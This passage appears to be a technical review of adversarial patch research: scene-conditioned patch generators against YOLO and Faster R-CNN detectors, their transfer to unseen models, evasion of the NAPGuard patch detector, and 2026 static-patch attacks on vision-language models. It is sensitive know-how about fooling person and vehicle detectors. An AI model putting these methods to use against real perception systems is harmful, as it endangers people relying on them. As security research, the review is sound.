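The gradient of the first term with respect to a number $z$ in the vector is $2\gamma z$, so the pull towards zero gets stronger as $z$ grows. Suppose the other losses keep pushing $z$ upwards with a constant gradient of size 0.5. Without the penalty, $z$ keeps growing. With $\gamma = 1$, it stops at 0.25, where the two gradients cancel. The recorded gradients stayed normal with this penalty.

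VAEs already have a standard way to keep latent vectors in check, the Gaussian prior. The encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for every number in the vector, the program draws a random value from that distribution, and the loss includes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big)$$

which is smallest at $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. Hu and colleagues compared no penalty, this prior and the squared-length penalty. The table shows AP50 at $\lambda = 1$.

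| Treatment of the latent vector | Reconstruction task | YOLOv5s | YOLOv8n |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| No penalty | yes | gradients exploded | gradients exploded |
| Gaussian prior | no | 19.0% | 45.0% |
| Gaussian prior | yes | 17.7% | gradients exploded |
| Squared length | no | 22.8% | 40.8% |
| Squared length | yes | 14.9% | 26.0% |

Training was stable in all three cases without the reconstruction task, so the instability is a side effect of using that task to remedy collapse. The squared-length penalty makes the reconstruction task usable but does not improve the attack by itself.

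The Gaussian prior also contains a squared term, $\mu^2$, so it is not obvious why it failed against YOLOv8n. Hu and colleagues conclude only that a Gaussian may be the wrong distribution for the latent vectors of attack patches. Another possible reason is the noise added by the random draw. If two scenes need very different patches, the decoder has to distinguish their latent vectors despite this noise. With a standard deviation of 1 and means at −2 and 2, about 2% of draws would still fall on the wrong side of zero. Training therefore favours moving the means further apart, which is the growth the penalty should prevent. The squared-length penalty adds no noise, so even values of −0.1 and 0.1 remain distinct.

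The strength of the penalty has little effect on AP50, which was 14.3%, 14.1% and 14.0% against YOLOv5s with $\gamma$ at 1, 0.01 and 0.0001. With $\gamma$ at 0.0001, the steady push in the example would let $z$ reach 2,500, so the real push is probably much smaller or fades during training.

### Choosing the balance automatically

The best value of $\alpha$ depends on the victim model, because some detectors give larger attack losses than others. A bad value makes the intermediate values of $\lambda$ useless. If $\alpha$ is too low, a patch for $\lambda = 0.3$ is already nearly a pure attack, and if it is too high, a patch for $\lambda = 0.7$ is still nearly a copy of the scene. Hu and colleagues adjust $\alpha$ during training with a statistic based on skewness, which normally measures how lopsided a set of values is:

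$$s = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{inv}}-\mu_{01}}{\sigma_{01}}\right)^{3}\right]$$

Here $\mu_{01}$ and $\sigma_{01}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reconstruction loss over only the pictures with $\lambda = 0$ or $\lambda = 1$. The program raises $\alpha$ when $s$ is above a target, normally zero, and lowers it when $s$ is below.

Take a batch of eight pictures and, to keep the numbers simple, reconstruction losses of 0.1 for the two with $\lambda = 0$ and 0.9 for the two with $\lambda = 1$. Then $\mu_{01} = 0.5$ and $\sigma_{01} = 0.4$. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, these four pictures have values of −1, −1, 1 and 1, and their cubes cancel. The other four pictures decide the sign:

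| Losses of the four pictures with other $\lambda$ | Cubes | $s$ | Effect on $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0.125, 1, 1 | 0.27 | rises |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | −1, −0.125, 0.125, 1 | 0 | stays |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | −1, −1, −0.125, 0 | −0.27 | falls |

In the first row, most of the patches already look like pure attacks. A higher $\alpha$ gives the reconstruction more weight and makes the patches look more like copies.

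Hu and colleagues write that they take the mean and standard deviation from the extreme values of $\lambda$ for stability, but this choice can also change the direction in which the controller adjusts $\alpha$. Ordinary skewness subtracts the mean of all eight losses, which is 0.625 in the first row, and gives −0.72. The controller would then lower $\alpha$ and make the imbalance worse.

The controller brought $\alpha$ to similar values from different starting points. When $\alpha$ started at 1, 10 and 100, it ended at 35.8, 36.9 and 33.1. $\alpha$ is presumably the ratio between the two weights, which would give the reconstruction loss about 97% of the total. AP50 was between 14.3% and 15.5% at $\lambda = 1$, but varied more in the middle of the range. At $\lambda = 0.5$, it was 32.0%, 32.9% and 38.5% in these three runs, and 43.8% in the run used for another comparison, so the same $\lambda$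 does not always give the same attack strength.

Changing the target had the expected effect on the intermediate patches. AP50 against YOLOv5s at $\lambda = 0.5$ was 50.3% with a target of −1 and 24.2% with a target of +1. The target also affected the pure attack, though less predictably. Against YOLOv8n, AP50 at $\lambda = 1$ was 26.0% with a target of zero, 29.4% with −1 and 32.9% with +1. Against YOLOv5s, it was 14.9% with both zero and +1, and 16.8% with −1.

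### How much the reconstruction task contributes

The gain varies greatly between detectors. The table gives AP50 on the COCO photographs at $\lambda = 1$ with and without the task. For comparison, the second column gives the result for the better of two static patches from the first version of *DynamicPAE*.

| Victim model | No attack | Static patch | Generator without the task | Generator with the task |
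|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 79.0% | 40.1% | 22.8% | 14.9% |
| YOLOv5m | 86.4% | 56.5% | 42.0% | 26.4% |
| YOLOv8n | 86.4% | 60.4% | 40.8% | 26.0% |
| YOLOv3-m | 91.9% | 65.9% | 8.23% | 6.24% |
| Faster R-CNN | 92.0% | 75.3% | 65.63% | 26.33% |

The reconstruction task lowered AP50 by 39 points against Faster R-CNN and by 2 against YOLOv3-m. Hu and colleagues suggest that it helps most with large models that are hard to attack, because such models may have more kinds of weakness. They also count YOLOv3-m among the larger models, however, so size alone does not explain the results. The gain was largest where the collapsed generator did worst and smallest where a single pattern already worked almost everywhere.

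A difference of 2 points is also not much larger than the variation between runs. The five runs with different starting weights and penalties ranged from 14.0% to 15.5%. One baseline changed by much more when the paper revised the YOLOv5s figure without the task from 29.3% to 22.8%, which cut the reported gain from 14 points to 8.

The reconstruction task helped less when the patch's position varied more at random, lowering AP50 against YOLOv5s only from 33.0% to 28.5%. Hu and colleagues reason that the generator then has less usable information about where its patch will appear, and so can adapt less. If the task worked mainly by overcoming noise from placement, one might have expected it to help more when that noise was greater.

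They also tested whether the design of the decoder could have the same effect. Skip connections carry data past one or more layers of a network and often make deep networks easier to train. The decoder follows BigGAN's design and has two kinds of skip connection. Ordinary ones run between its layers, and others feed the latent vector directly into later layers. The second kind should make the scene easier to use, because every layer has direct access to it.

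| Skip connections | YOLOv5s, without / with the task | YOLOv8n, without / with the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% / 17.1% | 49.4% / 31.3% |
| Only between layers | 22.0% / 17.7% | 44.0% / 27.1% |
| Both kinds | 22.8% / 14.9% | 40.8% / 26.0% |

The reconstruction task lowered AP50 in every row. Skip connections had a mixed effect, and without the task they weakened the attack on YOLOv5s. The task's gain on YOLOv5s depends on the baseline. It is 8 points in the standard design, but less than 4 points when the full method is compared with the best version without the task, which used no skip connections and reached 18.6%. For YOLOv8n, no version without the task came within 13 points of the full method.

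AP50 does not directly measure variety. Some of the variety in the full method's sample patches comes from those with $\lambda$ below 1, which have to resemble their scenes anyway. At $\lambda = 1$ the patches are less diverse, and Hu and colleagues admit that the generator has still found only a few patterns. The reconstruction task has reduced the collapse but has not produced a separate pattern for each scene.

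### The comparison with static patches

Across all the detectors in the main benchmark, the generator lowered AP50 by an average of 58.8 percentage points. Hu and colleagues report that this is 2.07 times the drop from static methods, which would put the static figure at about 28 points. In the first version, which used five detectors, two datasets and $\lambda = 0.8$, the average drop was 65.6 points and the ratio was 1.95. PGD, run separately on every image, lowered AP50 by about 51 points in that version.

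In the first version, the static patch with the largest average drop came from *T-SEA* (2022), a method that optimises one patch to also mislead detectors it was not trained on. The other static patch came from the GAN method of Hu, Kung and colleagues. A static patch came close to the generator only for YOLOv5m on the INRIA pictures, where the generator reduced AP50 to 32.3% and *T-SEA* reduced it to 35.0%. *T-SEA* was slightly ahead there by the stricter measure, which also counts detections with very low confidence.

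The comparison partly favoured the static methods, which were trained on the same dataset they were tested on, whereas the generator was trained only on COCO. The generator still lowered the AP50 of YOLOv5s on INRIA to 13.9%, compared with 36.5% and 35.2% for the two static patches. All methods used the same rules for the size and position of the patch. At $\lambda = 0.8$, the generator's patches also changed the picture less. On COCO, their LPIPS difference for YOLOv5s was 0.0075, about half that of the static patches.

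Other conditions also put these methods at a disadvantage. The GAN method searches only among natural-looking images, which limits its attack. *T-SEA* is designed for transfer between models, but this benchmark tests each patch on the model it was made for. *T-SEA* also did far worse here than in its own study, which reports an average precision between 1.4% and 1.7% for YOLOv5 with five different optimisers. The two results are not directly comparable because the patches differ in size and placement, but the original result shows that the method can defeat this family of detectors almost completely under favourable conditions. Hu and colleagues adapted *T-SEA* to small patches, and its settings may not have been the best for that task.

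The collapsed generator is the strongest reason to doubt the static figures. Its output is practically a static patch, yet it brought YOLOv3-m down to 8.2%, while the better of the two static methods lowered it only to 65.9%. A single pattern can therefore do far better against this detector than the benchmark suggests. The difference may come from the optimisation, since the generator trained for much longer than a typical static patch, on more data, and changed its pattern through the weights of a large network instead of pixel by pixel.

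Against YOLOv3-m, the generator therefore had nearly all of its lead over the static methods before it learned to vary its patches. Against YOLOv5s, the collapsed generator lowered AP50 by 17 points more than the static patch did, and adding the reconstruction task lowered it by another 8. The task accounted for about 16 of the 30 points of lead against YOLOv5m and 39 of the 49 against Faster R-CNN. The factor of 2.07 combines the benefits of better pattern optimisation and adaptation to the scene. A static patch optimised through the same network with the same computation would be a better baseline for measuring adaptation.

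### Training time and speed

Training took about 40 hours on one Nvidia A40, a data-centre graphics card. Once trained, the generator takes about 12 milliseconds to produce a patch on an older consumer card, or more than 80 patches a second. PGD took between 175 and 703 seconds for a batch of 32, depending on the detector, because it runs the detector at every step. The generator does not run the detector after training, so its speed is the same for every detector.

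In the 40 hours it takes to train the generator fully, PGD can produce about 16,000 adversarial pictures against YOLOv5s. Full training therefore saves no time for someone testing a detector on fewer pictures than that. But the generator came close to PGD's result after only 0.7 hours, so for an attack of similar strength, training starts to save time at about 300 pictures.

Each detector still needs its own generator. The controller removes the need to choose $\alpha$ again for each new detector, but the generator must be trained in full with the new attack loss.

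### Can a detector find the patches?

Hu and colleagues also tested a defence, NAPGuard, an object detector trained to find adversarial patches instead of people or cars. They inserted patches into COCO pictures and measured AP50 for both the victim detector and NAPGuard. A higher AP50 for NAPGuard means it found the patches more reliably.

| Patch | Victim YOLOv5s | NAPGuard | Victim YOLOv8n | NAPGuard |
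|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, Kung and colleagues | 40.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 97.7% |
| *T-SEA* | 48.3% | 71.0% | 60.4% | 97.9% |
| Generator, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 43.8% | 67.1% | 58.8% | 20.2% |
| Generator, $\lambda = 0.6$ | 36.3% | 75.4% | 46.5% | 32.3% |
| Generator, $\lambda = 1$ | 14.9% | 83.1% | 26.0% | 66.1% |

The paper's text and table differ on NAPGuard's score for the strongest patches ($\lambda = 1$). The text gives 95.3%, but the table gives 83.1% for patches made against YOLOv5s and 66.1% for those made against YOLOv8n. The text's scores for the two static methods match the table's scores for YOLOv5s.

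The text also concludes that NAPGuard finds the strongest generated patches more easily than static ones. This holds for patches made against YOLOv5s, but for YOLOv8n the static patches are easier to find, with almost 98% for both static methods and 66.1% for the generator.

The most worrying result for a defender is for YOLOv8n at $\lambda = 0.5$. These patches were about as effective as the *T-SEA* patch, but NAPGuard's score fell from 97.9% to 20.2%. Against YOLOv5s, patches of similar strength did not produce such a drop. In both columns, NAPGuard's score rises with $\lambda$, as expected, because the reconstruction loss makes the patches for lower values look more like the surrounding scene.

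NAPGuard had not been trained on patches from this generator. Lin and colleagues' diffusion patches also got past a patch-removing defence at first, but retraining the defence on such patches improved it considerably. A defender could easily retrain NAPGuard in the same way, because the generator can produce tens of thousands of training examples at any chosen $\lambda$ in a few minutes.

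## 2022 to 2026: performance on unseen models and in unseen physical conditions

Nearly all the results for Hu and colleagues' generator so far come from white-box tests in simulation. The generator attacked the detector it had trained against, and the tests placed its patches much as training had. In the physical world, an attacker may be unable to inspect the victim model, and a real street can differ from the simulated scenes in ways the training did not include.

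### How a generator overfits its surrogate

A black-box attacker can train the generator on a surrogate model, but the attack loss does not distinguish weaknesses that many models share from quirks of the surrogate. Suppose pattern A lowers the confidence that a person is present to 0.05 on the surrogate and 0.7 on other detectors, while pattern B lowers it to 0.15 and 0.3. B is far better against an unknown detector, but training on the surrogate alone leads to A.

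Training on an ensemble can correct this. The program averages the attack loss over several surrogates, as Brown and colleagues did for their toaster sticker. If a second surrogate responds like the other detectors in the example, the average confidence is 0.375 for A and 0.225 for B, so training now leads to B. The drawback is that each additional surrogate adds more computation than the generator itself. Hu and colleagues' generator needs about 5.5 billion operations for one patch, while the detectors need between 8.7 and 267 billion for one picture.

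A remedy that takes less computation is to vary the input at random, for example by slightly resizing the picture at each step, so that the pattern cannot depend on how its pixels line up with the surrogate's filters. *T-SEA* extends this to imitate an ensemble with a single detector. It varies the pictures, randomly strengthens or weakens the output of some of the detector's layers, and blanks out random parts of the patch. Each step therefore uses a slightly different network and patch, and the final static patch should not depend on any single detail. However, all these variants share the same trained weights, so training on them does not test the patch against a detector with a different design.

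### A generator for many target classes

An attack that optimises each picture separately can also overfit to that picture. A generator is less prone to this because the same weights have to work for many pictures. *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches on ImageNet classifiers. Every attack used Inception-v3 as its surrogate, changed each pixel of the digital picture by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, and aimed for one of eight target classes.

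| Attack | Success on Inception-v3 | Average success on six other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative, with momentum | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| The same, with random changes to the input | 95.6% | 2.4% |
| Iterative, 300 steps | 99.6% | 3.2% |
| Eight generators, one for each target | 94.2% | 45.1% |
| One generator for all eight targets | 93.4% | 51.1% |

Random changes to the input helped the iterative attack, but much less than replacing it with a generator.

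The generator in the last row is Yang and colleagues' own. An encoder turns the picture into a grid of features, and a small network turns the target class into a vector. The program attaches this vector to every cell of the grid, and a decoder turns the combined grid into numbers $f$, from which it computes the alteration

$$\delta = \epsilon\tanh(f)$$

With $\epsilon = 16$, no pixel can change by more than 16 levels. Clipping larger changes would also enforce this limit, but a clipped pixel gets no gradient.

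To find out why the alterations transfer, Yang and colleagues rescaled them into pictures and gave them, without the original photographs, to three other classifiers. The classifiers assigned the target class an average confidence of 0.35 to 0.46, compared with less than 0.01 for alterations from the iterative attack. The generator had evidently learned to draw features of the target class. Classifiers trained on the same data probably recognise a class by similar features, so a pattern built from those features can mislead several models.

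One generator could not handle all 1,000 ImageNet classes well, so Yang and colleagues trained 20 generators, each covering 50 classes. They put dissimilar classes together, so a group might contain a terrier, a bridge and a teapot. They judged similarity by the weights of the surrogate's last layer. When they grouped similar classes instead, the loss fell more slowly and the attack transferred less well. The 20 generators averaged 29.1% success on the six unseen classifiers, compared with about 2.5% for the best iterative attack. Street scenes are probably more alike than a terrier and a bridge, so a scene-conditioned generator may have more trouble telling them apart.

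The choice of surrogate also matters, because transfer between two models can work much better in one direction than in the other. In another test, with a limit of 10 levels and "sea lion" as the target, a generator trained on VGG-16 succeeded on 38.6% of pictures against the closely related VGG-19 but only 0.14% against ResNet-152. A generator trained on ResNet-152 succeeded on 29.8% against VGG-16.

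All of these tests were digital and allowed the generator to alter the entire image, so they don't show whether its advantage would hold for a small patch under random physical variation.

### Transfer from RT-DETR and from YOLOv5s

Hu and colleagues did not design their generator for transfer, but they compared it with *T-SEA* on detectors that neither method had used in training. The generator's ASR was 18.4 points higher than *T-SEA*'s when the surrogate was RT-DETR-L, a large transformer-based detector, but 6.2 points lower when the surrogate was the small YOLOv5s. They suggest that the generator's more complex patterns may explain its lower ASR with YOLOv5s, and that stronger regularisation might help.

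The generator's 18.4-point lead with RT-DETR-L as the surrogate is weak evidence of better transfer, because *T-SEA* hardly worked on RT-DETR-L itself. On COCO, the *T-SEA* patch lowered RT-DETR-L's AP50 from 94.2% to 93.3%, about the same as a patch of random noise (93.4%), while the generator lowered it to 57.3%. A patch that barely affects its own surrogate has little effect to transfer, so the lead probably comes mostly from the generator attacking the surrogate more effectively.

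The loss with YOLOv5s as the surrogate is more informative, because the generator was the stronger attack on YOLOv5s itself. It must therefore have relied more on weaknesses specific to that model. Complex patterns could be the reason, but so could *T-SEA*'s random blanking of parts of the patch, which the generator's training did not include. *T-SEA*'s random changes to the detector are a less likely reason, because Hu and colleagues used the same modified detectors with their generator. They did not measure the patterns' complexity or vary it while keeping everything else the same.

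Another of their observations gives this explanation some indirect support. Generators trained against four different detectors all produced patches that looked the same without the reconstruction task, but the patches differed from detector to detector when the task was added. A pattern common to all four probably exploits a weakness the detectors share and should transfer well among them. The task may make the patches stronger against the surrogate partly by making them more specific to it. To test this, one could train a generator on YOLOv5s with and without the task and try both on the other detectors. If the patches made without the task transferred better, closer adaptation to the surrogate would be the likely cause.

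### Choosing the place with a surrogate

A surrogate can also help to decide where the patch should go. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of a picture that raise a classifier's score for a given class. Its heatmap is

$$M = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A_k\Big)$$

where each $A_k$ is a grid of features from the classifier's last convolutional layer and $w_k$ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid. Take two grids with weights 0.5 and −0.2. If their values are 4 and 5 on the left of the picture and 3 and 0 on the right, the heatmap is 1 on the left and 1.5 on the right, so the patch goes on the right. Kazoom and colleagues computed the heatmap for the attacker's target class with a ResNet-50 and centred the patch on its highest point.

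With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture, Grad-CAM placement raised the ASR against DenseNet-121 to 99.7%, compared with 91.5% in the centre and 29.5% at random positions. Against ViT-B/32, a transformer classifier, however, the ASR was 33.4% with Grad-CAM placement and 98.0% in the centre. The training algorithm uses only the Grad-CAM position, which may put patches tested elsewhere at a disadvantage.

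Kazoom and colleagues describe their method as a conditional GAN that receives a real image and a target class, but their algorithm has no discriminator, and the generator's only input is a seed patch. The target class appears in the loss, so each new target requires new training, as with AdvGAN. With one seed and one target, the trained network can output only one patch, so the scene determines where the patch goes but not what it looks like. Cutting a new seed from each image would change this, but the algorithm has no such step.

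They also describe the attack as black-box, reporting an ASR of 99.8% or more for 64-pixel patches on several classifiers. This depends on which model supplied the gradients. The generator minimises

$$L = -\log P(y_{\mathrm{target}} \mid x_{\mathrm{adv}}) + \lambda_1\lVert p-\delta\rVert_2 + \lambda_2\lVert \phi(p)-\phi(\delta)\rVert_2$$

where $p$ is the patch, $\delta$ the seed, $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ the picture with the patch, and $\phi$ the features from a separate network. Kazoom and colleagues write that the first term raises the probability the victim assigns to the target, and their diagram passes the patched picture to the victim during training. They use the ResNet-50 surrogate only for the heatmap. They also describe no way of estimating a gradient from the victim's answers, which a true black-box attack of this kind would need. As written, the training therefore backpropagates through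 the victim, which makes it a white-box attack with black-box placement.

The probability is unlikely to have come from the ResNet-50, because that model should then have been the easiest to fool. With small patches in the centre, its ASR was 4.8%, the lowest of the six classifiers, while the others ranged from 65.9% to 98.0%.

The comparison of the loss terms is also hard to interpret. With Grad-CAM placement, the attack loss alone gave an ASR of 73.8%, adding either of the similarity terms gave about 75%, and adding both gave 99.99%. This resembles the benefit of Hu and colleagues' reconstruction task, since the similarity terms also make the generator reproduce its input. But the full method's figures in this comparison conflict with the main results. For what appears to be the same classifier and patch size, the ASR with the patch in the centre is 99.9% in one table and 79.9% in the other.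 Kazoom and colleagues printed no patches and left physical tests to future work.

### Training on an incomplete view

In a physical attack, the generator receives images from the attacker's camera, not the victim's. Hu and colleagues simulate this difference during training by giving the generator and the detector different versions of the same photograph.

For each photograph $X$, the program first draws the patch's location and the other settings $\theta$, which determine a mask $m_\theta$ of the area the patch will cover. The generator then receives

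$$P = \big[X_{\mathrm{local}},\ A(X),\ A(m_\theta)\big]$$

$X_{\mathrm{local}}$ is the area around the patch, and $A$ is a random distortion from RandAugment, a standard set that includes rotations, shifts and colour changes. The program applies the same distortion to the photograph and the mask, so the mask still marks the right place. If the result is invalid, the program draws another distortion. It inserts the finished patch into the undistorted photograph and gives that to the detector.

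The generator therefore has to produce patches that work well on average across the scenes that fit its view. Suppose a view comes from scene A with a probability of 70% and from scene B with a probability of 30%. A patch made for A has a loss of 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B, while a compromise patch has a loss of 0.25 in both. The average loss is 0.34 for the patch made for A and 0.25 for the compromise, so the generator should learn the compromise. If a clearer view raised the probability of A to 95%, the patch made for A would be better, with an average loss of 0.14. A generator whose view revealed nothing about the scene could do no better than a static patch.

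This method covers only part of the difference between two real cameras. The two versions of the scene come from one photograph, so the generator never gets a side view of a person while the detector gets a front view. Training also uses still pictures, so nobody moves between when the camera records the scene and when the display shows the patch.

### Wrong locations, CARLA and a 3D simulation

Hu and colleagues tested the effect of inaccurate locations by resampling the patch's position before inserting it, so that it no longer matched the position given to the generator. AP50 was 16.3% against YOLOv5s and 27.9% against YOLOv8n, compared with 14.9% and 26.0% in the ordinary tests. These differences are small, and the first is hardly larger than the variation between training runs. Either the generator learned to allow for such errors, or its patches depend little on the exact location.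 The new positions came from the same narrow range as in training, so the result does not cover larger errors.

They also used the driving simulator CARLA, where the generator's output covers a whole car instead of a small area on a person. Both of the generator's image inputs show the full view, because there is no small patch whose surroundings would matter. The comparison method is AdvGAN, which Hu and colleagues list as unsuited to physical attacks, so outperforming it is weak evidence of physical robustness.

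The test in a 3D simulation is more demanding, because the generator had trained only on flat patches inserted into photographs.

| Patch | ASR in the 3D simulation |
|---|---|
| Generator, basic 2D variation in training | 69.26% |
| Generator, wider 2D variation in training | 93.29% |
| Static patch from AdvReal | 98.27% |

The basic variation turns the patch only slightly and never tilts it away from the camera. Wider variation reduced the failure rate from about 31% to 7%, so most of the failures came from the narrow training range, not the generator's design.

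AdvReal optimised its static patch in the same 3D simulation that the test used, which gave it an advantage. The comparison therefore does not show that static patches are better in general, but it also gives no evidence that adapting to the scene made up for less realistic training. A comparison with a generator trained in the 3D simulation would be fairer.

### A camera, a laptop and a display

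For the physical tests, Hu and colleagues ran the generator on a laptop connected to a camera and a handheld display. A second laptop ran YOLOv5s. An experimenter held the display in front of the camera while others changed the room's lighting. The generator's patch changed with the light, and in both conditions shown it worked better than static patches from *T-SEA* and from the GAN method of Hu, Kung and colleagues. The attack still worked when reflections covered part of the screen.

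The main paper shows these demonstrations in a single figure, and the first version describes four supplementary videos. Hu and colleagues report no success rate over a fixed number of frames, distances or people, so readers can't compare the prototype with the printed glasses or the stop-sign stickers. The demonstrations also attacked the same detector the generator had trained against, so the paper has no physical test of transfer.

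It is also unclear how much changing the patch helped the attack. In one demonstration, the researchers moved the screen while giving the generator a fixed input. They describe the fixed input once as the entire observation, which would have made the patch static, and once as only the screen's coordinates. A simple control would be to freeze the patch when the lights change and compare it with one that keeps adapting. Playing back patches generated for a different room would show whether the patch needs to match the scene or only needs to keep changing.

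Photographs provide better evidence that the generator responds to the person in the scene. Hu and colleagues found that scenes with similar latent vectors showed people with similar actions, clothing colours or uncovered body parts.

Showing the patch on a display avoids some printability problems but introduces others. A display doesn't have the limits of ink, and the attacker can correct its colours at any time. Because it produces its own light, the patch darkens less than paper in a dim room. But the camera may use a longer exposure in the dark, which can make the screen too bright in the image. Sunlight and reflections can wash out the colours, and some screens change colour when viewed from the side. The lens, sensor and image processing still alter the picture, as they do with paper.

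The generator's training reflects this choice of medium. The loss includes total variation but no penalty for unprintable colours, and the training uses no learned camera simulator. It changes brightness by at most 0.05, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. *We Can Always Catch You* measured an average darkening of about 0.12 on this scale in printed patches, so printing this generator's patches could take them well outside the range it trained for. Hu and colleagues did not simulate exposure changes either, although they report that the patches withstood such changes in the demonstrations.

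### Static patches in 2026

More recent work on static patches points to tests that generators still lack. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* introduces TriPatch, which attacks three parts of a detector's output at once. Its loss lowers the confidence that a box contains a person, reduces the overlap between confident boxes and the real person, and interferes with non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. If a patch attacks only the confidence, the other parts may still help the detector find the person.

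The TriPatch researchers trained patches on eight detectors and tested each on all eight, using the INRIA pictures. The results table's labels and the accompanying text differ on which axis shows the training detector, but the overall average is the same either way. With the detector's output on clean pictures counted as 100%, mean average precision was 10.4% when the training and test detectors were the same and 16.4% when they differed. The patches therefore lost only a little of their effect on unseen detectors. The study also reports stronger attacks than *T-SEA*, but this comparison uses TriPatch's results on its own training detectors, so it does not measure transfer.

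The researchers printed TriPatch patches 24 cm wide and tested them from three distances and three angles, 20 times for each combination. They report that the patches worked best from the front at 1 to 1.5 metres. This range is short for a surveillance camera, and Cheng and colleagues had aimed for about 40 metres. The description of these trials does not name the detector, so it is unclear whether the researchers tested transfer. Even so, they counted 180 trials, which is more than Hu and colleagues report for their generator.

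Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, extended the comparison to vision-language models, which can draw a box around an object described in words. They optimised a separate static patch for each of six detectors and five small vision-language models. Because a patch can hide a person just by covering them, the researchers counted only pictures in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square. If a model passes this check in 90 of 100 pictures and the adversarial patch makes it fail in 45 of those 90, the attack success rate is 50%.

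By this measure, the patches succeeded in 18.2% to 78.3% of cases against the detectors and 9.2% to 57.7% against the vision-language models. Some models returned no box, while others drew one in the wrong place, which a robot or car may not detect as an error. The two most vulnerable vision-language models begin a box with a special token, which the attack can suppress. The other three write coordinates as ordinary text, so the attack has to move the box instead.

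Liang and colleagues then applied the same patches to street pictures from Waymo, a dataset recorded from moving cars. The table shows how the change of scene affected the results for four models.

| Model | Success in scenes like those in training | Success in Waymo scenes |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (detector) | 78.3% | 86.1% |
| YOLO26s (detector) | 65.3% | 38.7% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B (vision-language) | 55.2% | 15.4% |
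| Qwen3-VL-2B (vision-language) | 20.1% | 39.7% |

Static patches can thus become more or less effective in unfamiliar scenes, depending on the model. The prompt's wording can matter as much. A patch succeeded against MiniCPM-V 4.6 in 9.2% of cases with the training prompt and 42.7% with another. All the tests were digital and white-box. The patches for vision-language models contained shapes resembling text, while those for detectors had fine, high-contrast patterns, so transfer between the two may be difficult.

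A scene-conditioned generator might work better on the Waymo pictures because it could adjust its patch to each street, but it might also fail on views unlike its training data. Neither 2026 study tested such a generator. Training one against a vision-language model would take a lot of compute, because the victim model has to process each training example. Liang and colleagues optimised each static patch over 500 passes through 1,324 pictures, or about 660,000 examples, while the training schedule of Hu and colleagues' generator amounts to about 15 million.
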